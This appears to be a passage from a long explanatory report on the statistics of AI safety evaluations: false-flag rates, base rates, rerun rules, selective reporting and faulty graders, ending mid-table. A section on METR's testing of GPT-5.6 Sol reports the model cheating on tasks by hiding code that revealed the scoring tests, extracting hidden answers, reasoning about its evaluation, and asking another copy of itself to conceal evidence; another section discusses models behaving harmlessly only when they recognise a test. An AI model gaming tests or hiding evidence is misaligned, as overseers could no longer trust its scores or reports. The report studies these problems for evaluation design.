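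The share of false findings can be estimated from the distribution of significant p-values. When there is no real effect, a p-value is as likely to fall between 0.04 and 0.05 as between 0 and 0.01, so the p-values of false findings are spread evenly from 0 to 0.05. P-values from real effects cluster near zero. Suppose that 1,000 significant results include 30 with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. That band is a fifth of the range, so even if all 30 were false, there would be about 150 false findings in total, or at most about 15%. Jager and Leek fitted both distributions at once and estimated that 14% of the reported findings were false, with a standard error of one percentage point. The estimates for single journals ran from 11% to 19%.

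Commentators objected that the search had mixed clinical trials with other kinds of study, missed some ways of writing a p-value, ignored confidence intervals and counted several related results from the same abstract. Several expected the true rate to be well above 14%. Schimmack and Bartoš add that tiny real effects in weak studies are hard to distinguish from no effect, because the p-values have nearly the same distribution in both cases.

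Schimmack and Bartoš used a result they credit to Soric to estimate the largest share of significant results that could be false, given the data. If 100 tests give 30 significant results, that share is largest when power is 100%, because then all 70 nonsignificant results come from hypotheses with no real effect. Those 70 are 95% of the tests of such hypotheses, and the other 5% are about 3.7 false positives, or 12% of the 30 significant results.

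Journals leave out many nonsignificant results, so Schimmack and Bartoš had to estimate how many tests were run before this selection. They limited the search to clinical trials, added confidence intervals and used one result per abstract. They estimated that 13% of positive findings were false, with a 95% interval from 8% to 21%. Jager and Leek's method gave 19% on the same data. This is good evidence that most positive findings from trials in leading medical journals are not false, but the result may not hold in fields with weaker studies or less likely hypotheses. Even among these journals, the estimates ranged from 7% for the *Lancet* to 29% for *JAMA*, whose interval reached 55%.

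An AI laboratory has all its own results, so it can use Soric's limit without correcting for selection. If five of the 40 tests flag the candidate, the 35 passes should include about 95% of the acceptable properties. There are therefore at most about 36.8 acceptable properties and 1.8 false alarms, or 37% of the flags. The detection rate changes this figure only slightly, as the same five flags give an estimate of 36% if the rate is 80% and 33% if it is 50%. But the number of flags in one battery varies a lot by chance. Three flags would have given a limit of 65%, and eight would have given 21%.

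### False positives in online experiments

Technology companies run so many experiments that they can estimate base rates from experience. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different users and compares the results. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected published estimates of how often tested changes are real improvements, and calculated the share of apparent improvements that would be false, assuming 80% power. The share was 5.9% at Microsoft, where about a third of changes succeeded, and 26.4% for Airbnb's search team, where 8% succeeded. With 20% power, the share for Airbnb would be 59%.

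(For a success rate of 10%, Kohavi and colleagues give 22% rather than the battery's 36%. They count only significant *improvements*, which halves the false-alarm rate to 2.5%.)

Kohavi and colleagues' main example is a test that a website promoted as showing a 337% increase in conversions, meaning visits in which the user did what the company wanted. The old page had 3 conversions from 82 visitors and the new one had 12 from 75, with a p-value of 0.009. They calculate that a test this small had about 3% power to detect a 10% improvement. Even with Microsoft's high success rate, a significant result from such a test would be false 63% of the time.

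A reader of the online version objected that the test had plenty of power to detect a 337% improvement. Kohavi replied that power has to be calculated for an effect that is plausible before the experiment, and that improvements above 5% are rare. The authors had never seen one near 337% in tens of thousands of tests. A laboratory likewise has to judge which harm rates are plausible before it runs a screen. An 80% chance of detecting a harm rate of 4.25% is of little use in estimating the share of false flags if most real hazards have harm rates of 3%.

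### Several quantities under one name

Writers use "false-positive rate" and similar names for quantities that differ greatly. For batteries with four hazards and 36 acceptable properties, at a 5% threshold per test, the values are:

| Quantity | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Share of acceptable properties that get a flag | 5% |
| False flags among all tests | Share of all 40 tests that give a false flag | 4.5% |
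| Family-wise error rate | Share of batteries with at least one false flag | 84% |
| False discovery rate | Share of false flags in each battery, averaged over batteries | 33% |
| Science-wise false-positive rate | Share of false flags among all flags from many batteries | 36% |

The last two differ slightly because batteries with many flags tend to contain more false ones and have more weight when the laboratory pools all its flags.

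Jager and Leek call their 14% the rate of false positives. The 2019 Replication Index blog post *Ioannidis 2005 was wrong most published research findings are not false* uses "false discovery rate" for the share of significant results that are false. The pharmacologist David Colquhoun also used that name in a 2014 paper on misinterpreting p-values. In 2017 he changed it to "false positive risk", partly to avoid confusion with the quantity that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls. Kohavi and colleagues adopted the new name, but its abbreviation, FPR, also commonly stands for the false-positive rate. Schimmack and Bartoš use "false discovery risk" for the *maximum* share of false findings.

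A reader who sees "5% false positives" in a system card should ask what the 5% is a percentage of. If it means that 5% of acceptable properties get flagged, more than a third of the flags may be false.

### Why one flag is not an average flag

The 36% is an average across all flags, but a count of 25 harmful answers is far stronger evidence than a count of 14. Kohavi and colleagues similarly point out that results with p-values close to the threshold are false more often than average, and those with p-values far below it less often.

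The likelihood ratio for the count takes this into account. At a base rate of 10%, the odds of a hazard before the test are 1 to 9. Suppose that a hazard on this property means a harm rate of 4%, and that otherwise the rate is 2%. A count of 15 has a likelihood ratio of about 12, which changes the odds to 12 to 9, or a 57% chance that the rate is 4%. For 14 harmful answers the chance is 39%, and for 25 it is over 99%. The chance depends on the base rate as follows:

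| Base rate | 14 in 400 | 15 in 400 | 20 in 400 | 25 in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 81% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 38% | 96% | over 99% |
| 10% | 39% | 57% | 98% | over 99% |
| 25% | 66% | 80% | 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 85% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |

The remaining probability is the *local false discovery rate*, the chance that a flag with exactly this result is false. It is 43% for a count of 15 at a base rate of 10%. Under the same assumptions, 29% of all flags from this test, which are counts of 14 or more, would be false. About a quarter of the flags would have a count of exactly 14, and each of these is more likely false than true, so an engineer who applied the 29% average to them would trust them too much.

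The local rate depends on the harm rate that a hazard is assumed to produce, as well as on the base rate. If hazards of this kind usually produced a harm rate of 6%, a candidate with one would give about 24 harmful answers, and a count of 15 would leave only a 15% chance of a hazard. At this base rate, no assumed harm rate, or mixture of rates, raises that chance above 57%, because none fits the data much better than 4% does. The chance that this flag is false is therefore at least 43%, although its p-value is only 0.016.

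### The case against treating hypotheses as patients

Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, reject the whole approach. They argue that the share of false findings is irrelevant to judging a statistical test, and that using it adds to the confusion about significance and distracts from the evidence.

Mayo gives a longer argument in *TragiComedy hour* (2016), a post on her Error Statistics blog. She imagines a researcher drawing at random from an urn of null hypotheses, half of them true. The chance of drawing a true one is 50%. Mayo says it does not follow that the particular hypothesis drawn, say one about how far gravity bends light, has a 50% probability of being true, because the 50% describes the draw and the hypothesis is either true or false.

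Spanos makes a related distinction about Joan, the patient in his example. If she was picked at random from a population, the population's disease rate applies to her. If she asked for the test, perhaps because she felt ill, that rate may mislead because she is not a random member of the population. Most properties in a battery resemble the second case, because the laboratory tests for hazards it has some reason to suspect.

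Defenders of the screening model can answer Mayo's objection by claiming less. The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of Mayo's book of that name, works through a disease example and deliberately leaves open whether the result applies to one patient or to everyone who tests positive. A laboratory can apply the result to its flags as a group and say that about 36% of them are false, without giving any hypothesis a probability. It can use that figure to plan how many engineers should investigate flags, but not to dismiss a particular flag.

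Mayo accepts the screening model when the aim is to pick out cases worth further study, as in medical screening, airport bag checks and large genetic studies. Dethier also quotes her as saying that error statisticians can use a prior probability when it comes from real frequencies. A battery of evaluations is closer to a bag check than to a test of a theory of gravity, so her objection is weaker here than against Ioannidis.

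It is harder to answer her complaint that people can choose whichever description of the urn gives the result they want. Suppose that 10% of all properties in the laboratory's past batteries were hazardous, but only 2 of 60 in tests of harmful requests, and 3 of 10 in such tests on the first model of a new generation. The candidate could belong to all three groups. Given its 15 harmful answers, the chance of a hazard is 57%, 29% or 83%, depending on which group the laboratory uses. Choosing the group before the results come in prevents the laboratory from picking a convenient one, but does not show which group is right. The laboratory can learn that only by comparing its predictions with what it later finds out about its flags.

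Spanos (2019), in *Statistical Inferences vs. Probabilistic Deductions*, objects that judging a single study by a field-wide rate is guilt by association. He also points out that a medical device has fixed error rates, while a statistical test's error rates depend on its sample size, so a discipline has no general false-positive rate. This is a serious problem for estimates that assign one level of power to a whole field, but it matters less for a battery, because the laboratory can calculate the error rates of each of its 40 tests separately.

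A low base rate can also make a flagged candidate look innocent because of the group it belongs to. Dethier discusses Mayo's case of Isaac, a student from a town where only one person in a thousand is ready for college. He passes a readiness test that is wrong 5% of the time. If the town's rate is his prior, his chance of being ready is still only about 2%, so there was little point in taking the test. Dethier finds this troubling, especially since where people live often reflects discrimination.

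If a laboratory had found one hazard in its last thousand properties, it could dismiss the candidate's 15 harmful answers in the same way, because the chance of a hazard would still be only 1%. But unlike Isaac's test, the 400-prompt test gives a count rather than just a pass or a flag. With 25 harmful answers, the chance of a hazard would be 94% even at that base rate. Using the count keeps the base rate from overriding strong evidence, although the base rate still greatly affects how borderline results are interpreted.

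A high base rate causes the opposite problem, because most flags can be true even when the test is poor. Suppose 80% of the tested properties are hazardous and the test has a detection rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. About 89% of its flags would be true, compared with 64% for the good tests in the battery at a base rate of 10%. The poor test contributes little to this, since 80% of flags would be true if the laboratory assigned them by tossing a coin. Mayo objects that, under the screening model, a field would score well by badly testing hypotheses that were already likely to be true.

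Defenders of the model can reply that the flags are more likely to be true, which is what someone deciding what to fix wants to know. The philosopher Peter Achinstein similarly argues against Mayo that a test should give people a good reason to believe the hypothesis. Dethier answers that people also want what they believe to depend on what is true. Someone with one of 10,000 lottery tickets can be almost certain it lost without checking the draw, but would believe the same if it had won. Similarly, a laboratory that declares a property acceptable because 99% of earlier ones were is probably right, but it would have said the same about a hazardous property.

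Dethier concludes that examples about base rates do not settle the dispute between the two schools. For a battery, the practical answer is to publish each test's error rates and count separately from the assumed base rate. Readers can then see how much of the conclusion comes from the test, and substitute their own base rate if they disagree with the assumed one.

### Where a laboratory could get a base rate

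Colquhoun wrote that researchers hardly ever have a valid prior probability. Kohavi and colleagues reply that companies with many past experiments can construct good ones. In a comment on their paper, Kohavi gives a formula for this, which in terms of the base rate becomes

b = (f − α)/(d − α),

where f is the share of all tests that gave a flag. Suppose that ten *earlier releases*, with 40 tests each, produced 50 flags. Then f is 12.5%, and the base rate is (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 10%. Chance variation in the 50 flags alone leaves a range of about 6% to 14%, which puts the share of false flags between 27% and 51%. A single battery with five flags would give a base rate anywhere from zero to about 24%. These ranges assume independent tests, and tests that err together would widen them.

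*Confirmed flags* give a more direct estimate. If the laboratory investigates all 50 flags and finds that 32 are real, 36% were false. This requires a check much more reliable than the original test. To estimate how many hazards the test missed, the laboratory would also have to investigate some of the passes, or divide the 32 confirmed hazards by the 80% detection rate to get an estimated total of 40.

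That detection rate may be wrong. The laboratory can test it with *planted faults*, by deliberately training hazards into copies of a model and counting how many the battery detects. Planted faults can't supply the base rate, because the laboratory decides how many to plant. But if the battery detected only 60% of them instead of the expected 80%, the 50 flags would imply a base rate of almost 14% instead of 10%. Planted faults may also be easier to detect than natural ones, in which case the detection rate for natural faults would be even lower than 60%.

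All of these records describe past models, and a new one may differ in ways that matter. If ten earlier releases had no dangerous ability in virology, they may all have been too weak to have it, and the next model may be the first capable enough. Even if the ten were comparable to the new model, a record of 0 in 10 is compatible with a base rate as high as 26%. A new training method can introduce hazards that no earlier model had, and fixing known hazards can make the old base rate too high. The record is most useful for a small update that the laboratory tests in the same way as earlier small updates.

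When the record is doubtful, the laboratory can calculate the chance of a hazard for a range of base rates. For base rates between 1% and 50%, a count of 25 gives at least a 99% chance of a hazard, so the record hardly matters. A count of 15 gives a chance between 11% and 92%, depending on the base rate, so the laboratory would need more data on the candidate itself.

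## Checking a result: reruns, unreported runs and faulty tests

The easiest way to get more data on the candidate is to run the 400-prompt test again. But a laboratory that wants to release a model has a reason to keep rerunning the test until the flag disappears, so it should set its rule for reruns before it sees any results. Even a good rule doesn't help readers who don't know how many earlier runs went unreported, and it doesn't correct a faulty test.

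### How rerun rules change the error rates

Suppose the laboratory reruns any test that flags the candidate, up to three runs in total, and accepts the first pass. A hazard then stops the release only if the test flags it three times in a row. If the runs are independent and each detects the hazard 80% of the time, this happens 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. A smaller hazard that each run detects 50% of the time would be missed seven times in eight.

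Other rules do less damage. Every row of the table except the last assumes independent runs, each with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| What the laboratory does after a flag | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the flag stand | 80% | 5% |
| Reruns once and accepts a pass | 64% | 0.25% |
| Reruns up to twice and accepts the first pass | 51% | 0.01% |
| Reruns twice and accepts only two passes | 77% | 0.5% |
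| Reruns seven times and accepts only seven passes | 80% | 1.5% |
| Reruns once with about 1,000 prompts and accepts a pass | 79% | 0.25% |

A rerun with about 1,000 prompts would detect the same hazard 99% of the time, so it would remove almost none of the true alarms, while removing 95% of the false ones. A rerun of the original size would miss one hazard in five, as the first run did.

No rule in the table detects more than 80% of hazards, because a hazard that passes the first time is never retested. A laboratory that also wants to miss fewer hazards has to rerun some passes, preferably those that came closest to failing, such as counts of 11 to 13.

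A pass on a rerun doesn't cancel the flag. A hazardous model gives a flag and then a pass 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time, and an acceptable one does so 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of the time. A laboratory that stops at that point and reports a pass has results that a hazardous model is more than three times as likely to produce as an acceptable one.

### Drug batches that fail a test

Drug makers have also faced the temptation to retest after a failure. In 1992 the US government, on behalf of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sued Barr Laboratories, partly over how it handled failed tests. When a sample from a batch failed and a check of the laboratory work found no explanation, two more analysts tested the same sample. Barr released the batch if both new results and the average of all three were within the limits.

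In 1993, the US District Court for the District of New Jersey rejected this procedure in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*. It also rejected the government's position that a single failing result fails a batch unless the company can invalidate the result. The judge called it "extreme" to fail a batch because of one bad tablet in a million. He required a company to investigate a failing result before retesting, keep a written record and decide in advance when retesting would stop. If the results were still unsatisfactory at that point, the company had to reject the batch.

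Barr's procedure resembles the fourth rule in the table, which lowers the detection rate by only three percentage points, but the court had good reasons to reject it. With a lower limit of 90% of the stated dose, Barr could have released a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91, all close to the limit. The judge also thought the number of retests should depend on the history of the product and the batch. And retests of one sample are not independent, because anything wrong with the sample affects them all.

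The statistics in the opinion are weaker. In ordering one recall, the judge said that two passing retests after a failure gave a "sixty-six percent chance" that the passing results were right. That figure is the share of tests passed, not the probability that the batch is good. For the tests in the battery, one flag and two passes favor an acceptable model by 1.4 to 1. At a base rate of 10%, they leave a 7% chance of a hazard.

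A footnote in the opinion suggests that three passes out of four or five out of six are too few to overcome a failing result, but that seven out of eight might be enough. *Out-of-Specification Sample-Size Confusion*, a column by the statistician Torbeck, concludes that this figure "may be as good as any". BioPharm International, a trade magazine, blames "peculiar judicial conclusions" and FDA's later actions for turning a minor quality-control matter into a major one, but agrees that repeatedly testing a batch until it passes is the worst abuse.

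FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), the current guidance, calls this abuse "testing into compliance". It tells companies to set the maximum number of retests in advance and not to change it in response to the results. A company may discard a failing result only if it has documented an event that could reasonably have caused the failure. Otherwise it must consider all the results, passing and failing, when deciding on the batch.

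The FDA also warns against averaging the failing result with the retests. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, which is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80, 85 and 105 also average 90, but they show that something is wrong with the batch or the test.

Averages are most misleading when a test is meant to detect uneven quality. In the Barr case, one of the first ten tablets tested from a batch of aspirin with codeine had only about 65% of the stated codeine. Barr tested fifty more, found them all acceptable and released the batch. The court ordered a recall. Fifty good tablets do not show that the low result was a testing error, because an unevenly mixed batch contains both good and bad tablets. A language model can be uneven in the same way. If the 400 prompts were spread equally over ten languages and all 15 harmful answers were in one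 of them, the harm rate would be 3.75% overall but 37.5% in that language.

A failing result does not always block release. In an example from FDA, a batch first tests at 89.5%, just under the limit, and seven retests give between 98.8% and 99.1%. Nobody finds a laboratory error, and the production records and other tests are in order. The company might reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong, because the method is far too precise for chance to explain a gap of more than nine points. An AI laboratory can rarely argue this way, because harm counts are much noisier. A count of 15 followed by one of 8 is ordinary variation, so the second count gives no reason to discard the first.

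### Reading the answers before rerunning

The laboratory can follow the sequence the court required and investigate before rerunning the evaluation. For the candidate, this means reading the 15 answers the grader marked as harmful and checking that the model received the right prompts and settings.

Reading only those 15 answers biases the count downward. If staff find that two of them were harmless, the count falls to 13 and the candidate passes. But the grader may also have missed harmful answers among the other 385, which nobody has read. If one in a hundred of those is harmful, there are about four more harmful answers. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of the other answers, preferably without knowing how the grader marked each one.

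A laboratory that drops a flagged snapshot still has a reason to finish the investigation. The FDA requires an investigation even for a rejected batch, because the cause may have affected other batches. The same applies to other snapshots of the model, since they share most of their training.

### Fresh prompts and repeated prompts

Drug regulators distinguish a *retest*, which uses more of the original sample, from a *resample*, which takes new material from the batch. Similarly, an AI laboratory can give the candidate the same 400 prompts again or draw 400 new ones from the same pool.

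Repeating the same prompts shows how much the candidate model's answers vary between attempts, but not whether the first set happened to contain unusually many prompts that the model handles badly. If the software always picks the model's most probable next word, the rerun may reproduce the same 15 harmful answers.

Suppose the candidate's true harm rate is 2%, so that its 15 harmful answers were bad luck, and that two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.75, the median that Arawjo found on ordinary benchmarks. A prompt that drew a harmful answer the first time then draws another with probability 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.98, or about 0.755. A prompt that drew a harmless one now draws a harmful one with probability 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005. The expected count on the same prompts is

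15 × 0.755 + 385 × 0.005 ≈ 13.

On fresh prompts it is 8. A rerun on the same prompts would therefore seem to confirm a flag that was false.

The court was stricter about resampling than about retesting. It accepted resampling only where the official standards provided for it or where evidence suggested that the first sample was unrepresentative. Otherwise a company could keep drawing samples until it found a good part of a bad batch. For a harm rate, fresh prompts are better, because the claim is about the whole pool of prompts. But a laboratory that discards the first set of answers could likewise keep drawing prompts until it got a good result, so it should keep both sets.

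### Why a flagged score tends to fall

A flagged score usually falls on a fresh rerun, even if the hazard is real, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The laboratory reruns the test because the count was high, and bad luck is one cause of high counts. Over many runs of a model with a harm rate of exactly 2%, flagged runs average about 15 harmful answers and fresh reruns average 8. For a model with a harm rate of 4.25%, flagged runs average a little over 18 and reruns average 17.

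A fall from 15 to 10 therefore does not show that the candidate is acceptable, or that anything the engineers did in between helped. A count of 10 alone favors a harm rate of 2% over 4% by 3 to 1. The first count favored 4% by 12 to 1, so the two together still favor 4% by about 4 to 1.

The combined rate of 25 in 800, or 3.1%, is a slightly high estimate because the laboratory would not have run the second set if the first count had been low. The second count alone, 10 in 400, avoids this bias but uses only half the data. The laboratory can report both figures and say which run came first.

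### Tests that can stop early

A fixed number of prompts is inconvenient when the first few hundred answers are already decisive, or when 400 turn out to be too few. But a laboratory changes the error rates if it checks the results as they come in and stops when it likes them. If it ran up to 2,000 prompts, checked after every 400 and flagged the candidate whenever the p-value fell below 5%, the false-alarm rate would be about 13%.

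*Sequential tests* allow for this. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The laboratory chooses two harm rates beforehand, say 2% and 4%, and updates the likelihood ratio after each answer. It flags the candidate if the ratio reaches 20 to 1 in favor of 4%, passes it if the ratio reaches 5 to 1 in favor of 2%, and otherwise continues testing.

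For a model at exactly 2%, the average factor by which one answer changes the ratio is

0.02 × (0.04/0.02) + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 0.04 + 0.96 = 1.

The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. By the same reasoning in reverse, a model at 4% passes at most 20% of the time. These limits hold no matter when the laboratory checks the ratio, if it chose the two rates beforehand and the answers are independent.

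Seventy-nine harmless answers in a row would be enough for a pass. On average, this test needs about 230 answers for a model with a 2% harm rate and about 300 for one with a 4% rate. It detects the 4% rate at least 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the fixed test, which uses 400 answers. But the laboratory can't know in advance how long a run will take, and a model with a harm rate near 3% takes longest. The candidate's ratio of 12 to 1 after 400 answers would not have been enough for a flag, so the laboratory would have gone on testing unless the ratio had reached one of the limits earlier.

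Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the same idea to rule-out tests. When the dangerous capability is absent, their sequential version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees.

### Counting the runs nobody reported

To apply any of these rules, a reader must know how many runs there were. Before publishing a figure, a laboratory chooses a snapshot of the model, the standing instructions, a grader and, for tests of what the model does on a computer, an agent set-up (the tools and the program around the model). Three snapshots, four sets of instructions, two set-ups and two graders make 48 versions of what looks like one test in a system card.

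Suppose the rule-out test has a limit of 2% and clears a model that gives 3 or fewer harmful answers. A model exactly at the limit has a 4% chance of being cleared in one run. If the laboratory ran 48 independent versions of the test, and the model were exactly at the limit on each, the chance that at least one version cleared it would be 87%. Versions that share prompts are not independent, so the actual chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 4%. This can happen without any intent to deceive if the laboratory tries several reasonable versions and believes the one that looks best.

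*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented the practice on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many private variants and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

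Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names to measure the effect of luck alone. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap. Even so, a company that could withdraw the lower score would have gained four places. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

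Meta's variants were not identical, so choosing the best would have selected some real quality along with the luck. In a second experiment, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, but those two scores alone don't show how much of the difference is real. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the gain in its simulations, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize. Even with these caveats, the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. The paper's main remedy is to publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

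### Using the same test again and again

After seeing the 15 harmful answers, engineers will try to fix what caused them and then rerun the test. If they reuse the same 400 prompts, the candidate may pass because it has learned to handle those prompts, while its harm rate on others has hardly changed. This problem is different from running many tests, because each new version of the model depends on the earlier results.

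Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied an automated version of this process. A small language model proposed changes to a program that predicts the type of tree cover on a piece of land, with up to eight proposals in each of 200 rounds. In the simplest method, the proposal that scored highest on a fixed set of 2,000 examples replaced the current program if it scored any better. The researchers then checked each accepted change on 50,000 other examples. Over 30 runs, 75 of the accepted changes, nearly one in five, brought no real improvement.

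The paper's own method, REUSE, gives the proposing model only the program's decision to accept or reject each change, not the scores. The test set can therefore influence later proposals only through the record of these decisions, and the number of possible records is finite. After nine rounds with two acceptances, there are 2,304 possible records, because there are 36 ways to choose the two rounds and 8 × 8 ways to choose the accepted changes. REUSE divides a total error rate of 5% among all comparisons that could arise under any possible record. A comparison in the first round gets an error rate of 0.16%, and one in the tenth round after two acceptances gets about two in a billion.

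Neither REUSE nor a Bonferroni correction for all 1,600 possible comparisons accepted any false improvements in the experiment. The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for the reuse of the examples, so the experiment doesn't show that reuse itself caused many errors. But Bonferroni was so strict in the early rounds, with a limit of 0.003%, that it accepted few changes and raised true accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for REUSE.

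The simplest method also gained 7.0 points, despite its 75 false improvements. These did little harm if the goal was only a good final program, but they matter to anyone who relies on the claim that a particular change worked, such as a laboratory reporting that it has fixed a hazard. Sun and colleagues tested only one task, so the size of these effects may be quite different for language models.

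The simplest protection for the battery is to hold back a set of prompts from the engineers and use it once, after they have finished. A laboratory that can't produce new prompts for every attempt can follow REUSE's example and tell the engineers only whether the candidate passed.

### When the best of many attempts is the right result

A laboratory can legitimately take the best of many attempts when it wants to know whether a model *can* do something dangerous. One real success is enough to show that it can, and attackers will also try many prompts and tools. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Reporting the average from a single set-up would understate what a determined user could get from the model.

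The number of attempts still matters to the reader. Staying below the danger mark in all 48 set-ups is a stronger pass than a low score in one. If the model crosses the mark in only one of the 48, the result may be luck if the answers can be guessed, as on a multiple-choice test. The laboratory can check by rerunning that set-up with new questions. A working exploit or usable recipe needs no rerun to show that the model produced it.

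The best of several attempts is misleading when the laboratory claims an improvement or a low harm rate, because luck can make the result look better than it is. Suppose engineers compare ten snapshots and choose the one with the fewest harmful answers. That may be a good way to choose a snapshot, but its count probably understates how often it gives harmful answers. The laboratory should test the chosen snapshot on new prompts and report that count.

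### Faults that more data cannot remove

These methods all address errors due to chance, but a test can also be wrong in the same way every time. Suppose the grader in the 400-prompt test identifies every harmful answer but also marks 1% of harmless ones as harmful. A model with a true harm rate of 2% then has an apparent rate of almost 3%, and the false-alarm rate rises from 3.3% to about 31%. With 4,000 prompts and a threshold adjusted to match, it would be nearly 99%, so collecting more data makes the wrong result more likely. A correction for the number of tests would not help, because it is valid only if each p-value is correct.

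Faults can also hide a hazard. Suppose that in a test of dangerous ability, the answer keys for one task in five reject correct solutions. A perfect model would score 0.80, so a rule that flags scores above 0.80 would never flag anything. To find such faults, someone has to work through the tasks, check the answer keys and read what the model did. Tasks that every model fails are a good place to start, but tasks that models pass need checking too, since a model can pass by cheating.

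### Three scores for one model

METR, an organization that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent set-up. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions, and that code revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

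The time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the usual method puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success makes the estimate more than twenty times as high, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

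Each interval covers chance variation under one scoring method, so none includes the uncertainty about which method is right. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves by permitted means, which may be less than it could have achieved had it not cheated. Counting it as success credits the model with solving problems that it avoided. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. This would be fair only if the model did about as well on the tasks where it cheated as on similar tasks where it did not, and nobody knows whether that is so.

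METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, a judgment based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

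Although the cheating made the test a poor measure of software skill, it gave good evidence that the model breaks rules to get a high score. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary use.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 4% in ordinary use but recognizes nine out of ten test prompts and answers those harmlessly. Its harm rate on the test is 0.4%. It would almost always pass the 400-prompt test, and it would pass even the strict rule-out test 92% of the time. Running 40,000 prompts would estimate the 0.4% rate more precisely but would not reveal the 4% rate in ordinary use.

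METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This does not show that the model hid a dangerous ability or that its awareness made it behave better. METR found the open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents from its own use of the model, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model on the content of its written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

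METR acknowledges a weakness in the argument. Detecting obvious misbehavior is not much evidence that a laboratory would detect misbehavior that a model tries to hide, and in some of the incidents the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If a future model misbehaves much less in tests, it may be better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR says that an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

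## Turning the results into a release decision

After the checking, the people deciding on the release may still have doubtful flags and passes from weak tests. Some rule, even an unwritten one, connects the results to their choice between releasing the candidate and holding it back. Whether the laboratory should correct for the number of tests depends on that rule.

### When one flag stops a release

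The strictest rule is to hold back any candidate that at least one test flags. In the example with 40 tests, a laboratory following this rule would hold back 87% of the candidates that are acceptable on every property.

Correcting for the number of tests solves this problem but makes real hazards more likely to be missed, which is worse. The table compares three rules for a candidate that is acceptable in every area tested and for one with a single hazard of the size the relevant test was designed to detect.

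| Rule | Acceptable candidate held back | Candidate with one hazard released |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag stops the release, 5% per test | 87% | 3% |
| Any flag stops the release, Bonferroni correction | 5% | 67% |
| Four or more flags stop the release, 5% per test | 14% | 73% |

The 3% in the first row is low partly by luck. The test for the hazard misses it 20% of the time, and in most of those cases the laboratory holds the candidate back only because some other test gave a false alarm. If engineers then showed that the alarm was false, they would release the candidate with the hazard.

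The rule in the third row lets through most candidates with a single hazard, because one true flag hardly changes the total number of flags. It would work better for catching a model that had become slightly worse at everything. The rule may still appeal to a laboratory that expects two false alarms per battery and wants to act only on an unusually high number.

Some evaluators judge a model by the most severe danger that any test detects. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) use this rule in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each can detect and take the highest level detected as the estimate. They assume that tests never give false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. A laboratory with few sensitive tests for severe dangers then notices late that a model has crossed a threshold. Real tests do give false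 alarms, so the estimate can also be too high.

Drug regulators have a similar problem with animal studies. A company tests a new drug in male and female rats and mice, and pathologists examine the animals for many types of tumor, any of which can count against the drug. FDA's *Statistical Aspects of the Design, Analysis, and Interpretation of Chronic Rodent Carcinogenicity* (2001), which the agency still lists as a draft, recommends stricter significance levels for tumors that are common in untreated animals:

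| | Common tumor | Rare tumor |
|---|---|---|
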